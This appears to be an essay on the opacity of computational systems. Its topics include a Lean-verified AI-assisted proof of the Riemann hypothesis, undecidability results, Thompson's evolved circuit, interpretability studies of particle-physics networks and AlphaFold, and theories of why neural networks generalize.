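Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. There was no version for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

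The case for believing it is nevertheless very strong. Torres reports four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step. People can answer the first by reading a few definitions, and computers can largely check the others. Rubinstein's computers compiled every file and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. They then ran the proof through Lean's kernel and a second kernel written independently by other programmers, and neither found an error.

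Philosophers have argued about computer-assisted proofs since 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their computer spent over a month on 1,834 cases, and nobody has found a proof that a person could check unaided. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, because belief in the theorem rested on the reliability of a machine. Tyler Burge disagreed. We also rely on memory when we follow a long proof, without first testing our memory by experiment. Burge thought that relying on Appel and Haken's computer was similar, since it carried out their reasoning for them.

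*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* accepts Burge's argument but denies that it covers neural networks, since nobody can say what reasoning a network is carrying out. It proposes passing the network's proof to a checker that people understand. They can then have genuine mathematical knowledge of the result, even if the network is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey. The Riemann proof fits this description well, because Lean's kernel is transparent whether or not Claude is.

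That argument is about knowledge, and understanding requires more. Beisbart's imaginary scientist Susan had checked every step of a simulation without grasping why it produced its result, and a person who had checked every line of the Lean code might likewise not understand the proof. To understand a proof, a mathematician needs to see which ideas are essential to it, why they succeed where earlier attempts failed, and what else they could be used to prove.

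By that standard, understanding was partial but growing within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three sentences. Roughly, an estimate limits how far certain sums over primes can stray in one direction, standard analysis then shows that the functions have no zeros to the right of the line at ½, and a known symmetry rules out zeros to the left. Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models, and its second version is 265 pages long. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not yet prove it, and it relies on the Lean code where the written account is incomplete.

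Mathematicians often take the ability to reuse a method as a sign of understanding it. Nine days after the announcement, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) adapted the argument to a wider class of functions. This is good evidence that the method can be reused, but weaker evidence that people understand it, because an AI model may be able to adapt an argument that no person has fully absorbed.

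The length of the original proof turned out to be a poor guide to whether people could take it in, because the proof could be greatly shortened. A person who read one line a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 136 years to read the original 17 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in 32 weeks. A shorter proof is not always clearer, and Sernau's group also released a 300,000-line edition that they intended to be more readable.

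Users of Miller's test don't need any of this understanding. They need to know that the theorem is true, and the checks establish that. Mathematicians who want to know why primes behave as they do still have much work to do. A checked proof removes opacity in the sense of a barrier to knowing, but it may only move the barrier to understanding from the program to the theorem behind it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

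People have closed some of these gaps and may close others, but theorems show that no single method could close all of them. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input.

Suppose that such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that D halts, and halts if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

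The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a correct method does exist for Antihydra alone. It is either a program that prints "halts" or a program that prints "never halts", though nobody can prove which. People can also work out whether each program in a large group halts. There are about 63 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state Turing machine with two symbols, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports how an online collaboration settled all of them. Of those that halt from a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can now find out whether one of these machines halts from a blank tape by running it for that many steps, since if it hasn't halted by then it never will.

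The same caution applies to a 1972 theorem of Conway's that seems much closer to Antihydra. Conway proved that no general method can decide the outcome for every rule in a broad family that includes rules like Antihydra's. The family is named after the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1, always leads to 1. Dos Santos and colleagues point out that Conway's result does not show that any particular machine's outcome is unprovable. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about the Collatz conjecture itself.

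Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, such as "doubles every number it receives", not properties of its text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a program has that property.

The proof turns any such checker into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose that C could tell whether any program doubles every number. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, write a new program q that takes a number, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then doubles the number. q doubles every number if p halts on x, and otherwise never reaches the doubling step. C's output for q would therefore reveal whether p halts on x, which Turing showed no general method can do. The same construction works for other properties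 if q runs a program that has the property instead of doubling the number. If a program that never produces any output would also have the property, the proof uses the property's absence instead.

Engineers can still verify software in practice, because Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that is always right and always gives an answer. They can prove things about one program at a time, write in a restricted style that makes proofs easier, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

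The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^1000 different configurations. If it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a configuration, and it will then loop forever. A frozen network with a fixed number of layers is even simpler, because it always finishes after the same number of multiplications and additions. One could settle any precisely defined property of the digit classifier's outputs by trying all 10^1888 possible images. That would take an infeasible amount of computation, but Rice's theorem does not rule it out. People who cite the theorem to argue that nobody can understand neural networks need to specify the networks, their memory and the property in question.

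### Machines that the standard axioms cannot settle

Other theorems concern individual programs. Nearly all modern mathematics rests on a list of axioms about sets called ZFC. A program can work through every possible proof from these axioms and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program never halts, but ZFC cannot prove this, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

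Such a program need not be very large. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, wrote that the smallest known Turing machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle "seems to be" one with 549 states. Dos Santos and colleagues cite a conjecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that ZFC already fails to determine how long the slowest halting machine with 20 states runs. They regard the idea that ZFC cannot settle six-state machines like Antihydra as speculative. If Antihydra halted, a list of its steps would prove it, so a proof that ZFC cannot settle whether Antihydra halts would show that it never does.

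This barrier is provable, but it depends on the choice of axioms. In November 2026 theHigherGeometer passed on news of a 192-state machine, found with an AI model, that halts only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. ZFC can, because it proves that New Foundations is consistent. Similarly, mathematicians could settle the 549-state machine by adding a stronger axiom to ZFC, if they were willing to trust it.

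Despite the barrier, we fully understand how the machine works. We know what it is searching for and why it will keep searching if mathematics is consistent. This is in a sense the reverse of the Riemann proof, where the computer check gave certainty before anyone could follow the argument. Here people can follow everything the machine does but have no proof that it will keep searching.

### When learnability is undecidable

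In *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David and four colleagues showed that this kind of independence arises in a machine learning problem. A learner sees a random sample of numbers from an unknown source that produces only finitely many different numbers. The learner must then name a finite set that will contain most of the numbers the source produces in future.

This is easy with whole numbers. The learner names every number from 0 up to the largest in the sample. After 44 observations, the chance that more than 10% of future numbers will be larger than the sample's largest is at most 0.9^44, or just under 1%.

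With real numbers between 0 and 1 the trick fails, because infinitely many are smaller than any given one. Whether another method works depends on how many real numbers there are. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be reordered so that the predecessors of each one form a list, with a first entry, a second entry and so on. The learner takes the number in the sample that comes latest in this order and goes through its list of predecessors until it has found the rest of the sample. The latest number and the predecessors checked form a finite set, and Ben-David and colleagues show that such sets are good enough. They also show that no learner can succeed if there are vastly more real numbers than the continuum hypothesis allows. ZFC, if consistent,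 is compatible with both possibilities, so it cannot be used to prove or disprove that the problem is learnable.

This result is far from any actual AI system. A "learner" here is any mathematical function, including functions that no computer could carry out, and nobody can write down the reordering it needs. Computers also don't store arbitrary real numbers. A 64-bit number has at most 2^64 possible values, so a learner could satisfy the definition by naming all of them. Most importantly, the theorem is about whether a successful way of learning exists, not how a trained system gets from its inputs to its outputs.

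## Systems that rest on unknown natural laws

Wood and Rebera's first reason covers natural laws as well as mathematics. Engineers may not know the physical laws that govern the computing device, or scientists may use a device they understand to predict something in the world that no theory explains.

### A circuit bred on a chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had a computer design an electronic circuit by trial and error. The circuit, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997), had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Its output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

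Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with circuits that software can rearrange. It had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each connected to its four neighbours, and the experiment used only a 10 by 10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of these 100 cells did and which neighbours' signals it used. The chip had no clock or other timing component. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

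The search began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining strings, mostly high-scoring ones, and flipping a few bits at random. Each test took five seconds, so testing 5,000 generations took more than 14 days.

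The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied the input to the output. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then looked for cells that did nothing by fixing their outputs at constant values and undoing the change whenever performance suffered. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

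The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but made some errors at 23.5°C and at 43°C. When Thompson moved the final generation to another region of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower. Another 100 generations there restored perfect performance.

### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and Paul Layzell later examined the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They found that it also did worse on a second chip of the same model. They treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and worked out that the circuit goes quiet within a few tens of nanoseconds of the input going high, and stays quiet until the input drops. The output takes the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the drop.

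The high part of a cycle lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The circuit responded to the length of this pulse, even though no one could detect any activity in the circuit during it.

Thompson and Layzell could explain what the circuit does after the pulse ends. One part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the wires that carry these signals and slightly alter their timing. But the two researchers could not find out what stored the length of the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden signals and self-heating, and guessed that some stray capacitance, an unintended store of electric charge, slowly filled or emptied during the pulse.

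No law of nature seems to have been missing, since physicists already had good theories of electric charge and semiconductors. Thompson and Layzell lacked a fact about one piece of silicon. This was a barrier of present knowledge, which better measurements might have removed. If nobody kept the chip, the barrier may now be one of missing records, because more than one mechanism could fit the surviving measurements.

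Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which short tests would not reveal. The partial explanation still allowed Thompson and Layzell to conclude that such a change was very unlikely here, because every high pulse returns the circuit's logic to the same state.

### Digital and analogue hardware

Engineers design ordinary digital computers so that such details don't affect the result. A 5-volt chip might treat anything above 3.5 volts as a 1 and anything below 1.5 volts as a 0. A gate that receives 4.6 volts instead of 5 still outputs a clean 1 or 0, so small errors don't build up. A clock gives the voltages time to settle before each step, so two chips with slightly different delays produce the same bits. Thompson used a chip meant for digital circuits but left out the clock, and the search produced circuits that used behaviour designers normally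 exclude.

Digital design can work even when a natural law is unknown. In 1956 Dudley Buck, an engineer at MIT, described the cryotron, a computer switch based on superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals. Physicists had known of the effect since 1911 but had no accepted explanation until 1957. Buck only needed to know that a strong enough magnetic field brings the resistance back. Anyone could have followed the logic of a computer made of cryotrons without knowing why the metal superconducted.

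In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge objects to the idea that people could inspect every aspect of a device. Manufacturers often know only roughly how their instruments work, and running a program on real hardware introduces small changes that even its programmers may not know about. For example, many computers give slightly different answers for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), because they store only a limited number of digits. But this difference, in the sixteenth decimal place, follows from published rounding rules, not from unknown physics. Hardware sometimes fails, but engineers can usually detect this by repeating the calculation on another machine. Unknown device physics is therefore a very weak reason to call a network opaque if it runs on ordinary digital chips.

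Analogue hardware gives up some of this protection for speed or lower power use. It can represent a weight by how easily a component conducts electricity, and an input by a voltage. The current through the component is the product of the two. Joining several wires adds their currents, which gives the weighted sum that a layer needs. If a component conducts 3% too well, its weight is 3% too large. Neuromorphic chips, whose components imitate nerve cells, often work partly this way.

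Engineers who copy weights from a digital network onto an analogue chip know what each component should do and can measure how far it is off. If they train the physical device itself, the training may come to rely on physical quirks that the weights don't record, as Thompson's search did. New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* describes such training for a material containing carbon nanotubes. The training changes voltages to find existing conductive paths that can perform a computation, without moving the tubes. To understand such a device, people would have to study the material as well as the program.

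Thompson proposed testing every candidate evolved circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly. This would rule out some of the strangest explanations for how the winning circuit worked, but it would not show how it worked.

### Link uncertainty

The other possible gap is in people's knowledge of the world. In a conventional simulation, the programmer has to supply equations for whatever is simulated. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that building a machine learning model mostly doesn't depend on the theory of the field where scientists use it. A network can therefore make good predictions about something nobody can explain.

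In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan thinks that scientists can use a network they don't understand to understand the world. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

The argument starts from a completely transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needs a majority of its own type around it. Anyone can follow every step, but the steps only show how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in an actual city, researchers also need evidence that people there move for this reason.

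Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Link uncertainty is low, because doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly relies on doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only on signs of disease.
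- The last predicts from dating-site photographs whether people identify as gay or straight. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures. Here link uncertainty is very high.

Schelling's model shows that transparency is not enough for understanding the world, but it's less clear that opacity does little harm. Suppose doctors tended to draw ink marks next to suspicious moles before photographing them. A network could then do well by detecting ink. Medical knowledge about moles would not reveal this, so someone would have to find out what the network was using. Sullivan partly accepts this by assuming that developers have some high-level knowledge of the network, for instance from maps of which parts of an image most affect its output.

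Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen argues that a trained network, unlike Schelling's board, is grounded in data from the start, but scientists don't know the causes behind the patterns it has found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty", a term that seems to fit Deep Patient better than "link uncertainty" does. Deep Patient's predictions are closely tied to real patients' records, but they don't show why one entry tends to precede a certain disease.

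### What a network has learned

Boge thinks Sullivan's account leaves out a dimension of opacity. People may not know how a network calculates its output, which can also happen with a complicated simulation. But they may also not know what the network has learned, meaning which information in the data it relies on. Either problem can occur without the other. Someone might establish that a network relies on ink marks without being able to follow its arithmetic, or follow the arithmetic without recognising that a certain sum detects ink.

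Boge's main example comes from particle physics. In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) simulated a million proton collisions that produce an electron and a positron, its antiparticle. In some, the pair came from a hypothetical heavy particle, and in the rest from an ordinary process involving a photon. The network received only the energy E and momentum p of the electron and the positron, and had to tell the two sources apart.

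Physicists would do this by working out the pair's invariant mass m, which reveals the mass of the particle that produced it. In suitable units,

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

If the electron and positron each have an energy of 500 GeV (a unit particle physicists use for both energy and mass) and fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and m is 1,000 GeV. That is the mass Chang and colleagues gave the heavy particle. If they fly off at right angles to each other with the same energies, m is about 707 GeV.

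To test whether the network relied on m, Chang and colleagues used a method called planing. The more common a collision's value of m was, the less weight they gave it. If ten times as many collisions had a mass of 1,000 GeV as had 600 GeV, each collision at 1,000 GeV counted a tenth as much. They did this for both sources, so that m no longer helped to tell them apart, and then trained new networks on the weighted collisions. The table gives the chance that a network scores a random collision with the heavy particle above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

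| Training data | No hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Energies and momenta | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Energies, momenta and m | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| Energies and momenta, after planing m | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Giving the deeper network the value of m as an input did not improve its performance, which suggests that it was already extracting this information from the energies and momenta. Removing the information reduced its performance to chance.

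The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than Boge's conclusion that the network must have discovered the mass by itself. Planing shows which information in the data is useful, and a network that scores 0.989 must be using it, but the network need not calculate m as a separate number. Chang and colleagues make a similar argument using a network that separates points inside a circle from points outside it. The network finds a round boundary but cannot identify it as a circle.

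This success also depended on knowing the answer, because Chang and colleagues had written the physics into the simulation and so knew that m was the only real difference. In a second version of the experiment, the heavy particle also affected the directions in which electrons and positrons flew. After planing m, the simpler network still scored 0.627. Chang and colleagues inspected the data and noticed that electrons tended to fly closer to the line of the beam than positrons did. Planing a measure of this difference along with m lowered the simpler network's score to 0.524, and a deeper network scored only 0.532.

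With real data from an unknown particle, nobody would know in advance which quantities to plane. Chang and colleagues suggest trying a large set of candidates, but the right one might not be among them. The barrier is a lack of present knowledge, since people could carry out the test if they had the right physical concept. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke similarly describe the opacity that machine learning brings to particle physics as contingent, and argue that physicists can overcome it to some extent.

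### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which often determines what the protein does in the body. Finding a shape by experiment is slow and expensive, and by 2020 scientists had determined only about 170,000. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has since predicted more than 200 million shapes from amino acid sequences alone. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold.

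According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, no known general principle explains how proteins fold, and AlphaFold has not led scientists to one. The basic physical laws are known, however, because electrical forces and quantum mechanics govern the atoms of a protein as they do other atoms. People lack a manageable way to work out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes, too many to check one by one.

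AlphaFold must have found some sort of shortcut, and researchers disagree about what it is. It compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, which gives clues about the protein's shape, for instance because amino acids that touch tend to change together. An American Physical Society (2022) commentary describes James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov's hypothesis that these clues only provide a starting point, and that AlphaFold then searches nearby for the shape with the lowest energy, using a learned approximation of energy. If so, AlphaFold has learned something like the physics of folded proteins.

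*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested a later version, AlphaFold 3, by changing or deleting amino acids in 200 proteins. The predicted shapes stayed the same even after changes to as many as 40% of a protein's amino acids, including changes chosen to make it unstable. If the network had learned the physics, its predictions should have changed in at least some of these cases. Carlos Outeiral (2026), in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, also thinks that AlphaFold 3 tends to memorise its training data, and notes that it sometimes places atoms so close together that they collide. Outeiral trusts AlphaFold 2 more, and Roney and Ovchinnikov tested that earlier version, so the two views may both be partly right.

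*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* calls whatever principle AlphaFold uses "strongly opaque", which means that no human knows it or has any way of finding out. The paper takes this as a starting assumption, but it seems premature to assume that no one can find out. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) altered the internal calculations of three similar networks, observed the effects, and found the same two-stage process in all three. In the first stage, the networks use properties of single amino acids, such as electric charge, to build up information about pairs of them. This shows that researchers can find out some of what such networks do, though it is far from a theory of folding.

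The barrier to understanding AlphaFold is thus one of present knowledge. It would be one of human capacity if every accurate account of how sequence determines shape were too long for a person to take in. That could be true, since evolution did not select proteins for being easy to summarise, but nobody has shown it.

### Aspirin and the limits of the system

Medicine has relied on unexplained treatments for much longer. The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for decades without knowing how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. This explanation came 72 years after the drug went on sale and required no change to it.

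*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* distinguishes such drugs from AlphaFold. Trials can establish that paracetamol generally reduces fever, even if nobody knows exactly how, but not that it will work for a particular patient. Each AlphaFold prediction is about a particular protein, so a good average record may not be enough for scientific knowledge of that protein's shape. Durán, by contrast, argues in *Beyond Transparency* (2026) that a reliable algorithm can justify belief in its outputs. Biologists can also avoid the dispute by checking an important prediction in the laboratory. As Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, a hypothesis's opaque source matters much less if scientists go on to justify the hypothesis in another way.

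The location of the path from input to output matters more for opacity. With aspirin, the path from pill to pain relief runs through the patient's body. Chemists in 1899 knew what the pill was made of, but they didn't understand the process because they didn't know enough about the body. AlphaFold takes a sequence and predicts a protein's shape entirely inside a computer, and no actual protein folds in the process.

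Ignorance about how proteins fold doesn't by itself make AlphaFold opaque. A printed list of every protein shape that scientists have measured would be a transparent system without explaining how proteins fold. A system can also be opaque when the laws are known. Chang and colleagues knew all the physics in their simulation, but still had to run experiments to find out what their network was using. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* draws a similar line between the external problem of checking a model against the world and an internal problem about the model's own workings.

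Explaining why a system succeeds still requires knowledge of the world. A full account of AlphaFold's arithmetic would explain why it predicted a certain shape for a protein, but not why the real protein takes that shape. Such knowledge also makes a system's internal workings easier to understand, because people can recognise invariant mass in a network's behaviour only if they already have the concept.

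The line is harder to draw when a system acts on the world and then responds to the result. An automated insulin pump measures a patient's blood sugar, delivers a dose, and measures again. Its code may be short and clear, but each new reading depends on how the patient's body handled the last dose. Understanding how the pump and the patient behave together requires understanding both, so gaps in our knowledge of physiology make the combined system opaque.

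## The missing theory of how neural networks learn

AlphaFold's success is hard to explain partly because nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold. There is also no general theory of why neural networks, whatever their task, work on data they weren't trained on, even though people know exactly how to train them. If Wood and Rebera's point about unknown mathematics applies to ordinary AI systems, it probably applies here.

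### Gradient descent

The basic training rule, gradient descent, fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all the network's weights after t steps. The loss, L, measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. The gradient, ∇L, gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight were increased. The developers choose the step size, η.

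Suppose a network has a single weight w and multiplies its input by w. Its only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 3. If the loss is ½(w − 3)², the gradient is w − 3. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 0.3, then 0.57, then 0.813, and so on towards 3. Large networks use the same rule or a refinement of it, and usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

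The rule only reduces the loss on the training examples. A network could score perfectly by memorizing them and still be useless on anything else. Researchers use the term "generalization" for success on new data, and the puzzle is why trained networks generalize so well.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how hard it is to explain neural network learning in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. They then replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the networks with the same settings. With the true labels, all four networks in the paper's table scored 100% on the training images.

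| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Memorising took only modestly longer than learning the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

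This was a problem for statistical learning theory, the standard account of generalization. The theory's basic idea is that if a training procedure can choose from only a few models, a model that fits many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck. Suppose there are N possible models and m training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 95%, no model's error rate on new data differs from its error rate on the training data by more than

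√(ln(40N)/(2m))

For 1,000 models and 50,000 examples, this limit is about one percentage point. But the small Inception network has 2^52,780,864 possible settings if it stores each weight in 32 bits, which raises the limit to about 1,900 percentage points. The limit still holds, but it is useless because the gap can't exceed 100 points. Theorists have subtler measures of a network's flexibility than its number of possible settings, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual ones fail too.

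The random-label results undermine the possible reply that training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of the settings. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A guaranteed limit on the gap, if based only on the network, the training procedure and the number of examples, would have to hold in both cases, so it could not be below 90 points. An explanation of the smaller gap therefore has to take the data into account.

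The usual precautions against memorising do not explain the result either. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising large weights and randomly cropping the images. With both, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test images, only about three points more than without them.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theorems give conditions that guarantee good generalization, but a network can generalize well without meeting them.

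### Is simplicity the answer?

Many researchers think that gradient descent favours simple solutions among those that fit the training data. This can be proved for some models. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs of 1 and 2 and a correct output of 5. The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit this example perfectly, but for new inputs of 1 and 0, the first pair gives 5 and the second gives 1. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent always changes the second weight twice as much as the first, so it arrives at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

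It is less clear why solutions with small weights should predict well. Zhang and colleagues classified images of handwritten digits using a method that finds the solution with the smallest weights. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but also increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

Sterkenburg and colleagues see a wider gap in the explanation. The classical theorems connect generalization with the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the one model that training selects. They know of no comparable theorem for a single model's simplicity, which also depends on the language used to describe the model. Some newer bounds give useful numbers for real networks, but only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in a language chosen beforehand. A large part of what needs explaining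 is why real data can be fitted by such models.

The appeal to simplicity may well be correct, but it is incomplete without an explanation of why the patterns in photographs or text are the kind that gradient descent tends to learn. These patterns may come from the world itself or partly from the way people collect and organise data.

### Five lines of evidence for a theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite five kinds of evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* to argue that researchers are beginning to fill such gaps. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" and model it on physics. It would predict measurable quantities, such as the loss, from a description of the network, its data and its training.

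**Solvable networks.** Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but omits the step that replaces negative numbers with 0. It can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it could not solve the two-input task from the first section. Its training still has much in common with that of ordinary networks.

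In the smallest example, the network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is s times the input. If a and b start out equal and the steps are tiny, their product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

in suitable units. Growth is slow at first because u is close to 0, then speeds up, and finally levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, u takes 1.33 units of time to get halfway to its target if s is 3, but 3.45 if s is 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting weights, a larger linear network behaves like many such pairs side by side. It therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first. A network with one layer would get halfway on strong and weak patterns at almost the same time, so the formula explains how adding a layer creates this order.

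Theorists study networks with infinitely many units per layer, much as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many molecules. They have found that training can be "lazy", where the weights hardly move, or "rich", where the hidden units adapt to the data.

The difference also appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell although the weights barely changed, because even tiny changes had large effects on the output. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network's three units.

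**Simple empirical laws.** The best known are scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as developers add data, computing power or weights. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the effect of adding data in three steps:

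- In a text of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations between tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/√P.
- The true correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks in proportion to 1/n^β. A model can only use correlations that stand out from the noise, so the length of context it can use grows in proportion to P^(1/(2β)).
- Knowing the previous n tokens leaves some avoidable uncertainty about the next one, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n^γ.

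Together, these steps imply that the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to P^(−γ/(2β)). For TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent is about 0.185. Ten times as much text should then remove 35% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss should take about 42 times as much text. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models on both collections, and the models' losses agree well with these predictions.

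This is a real but narrow success. The models in the experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The prediction also doesn't come entirely from the text. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained networks, since counting long sequences directly would take far too much text.

Liu and Gore (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponent is about 1/3 for a wide range of data because of the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. If so, ten times as much data would remove 54% of the avoidable loss. They point to published estimates of 0.28 and 0.37 for Chinchilla, a well-known family of language models. The two theories may partly describe different training conditions, but they disagree about whether the exponent comes mainly from the data or from the network. Rigorous proofs can't yet settle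 this because, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), they don't yet cover deep networks.

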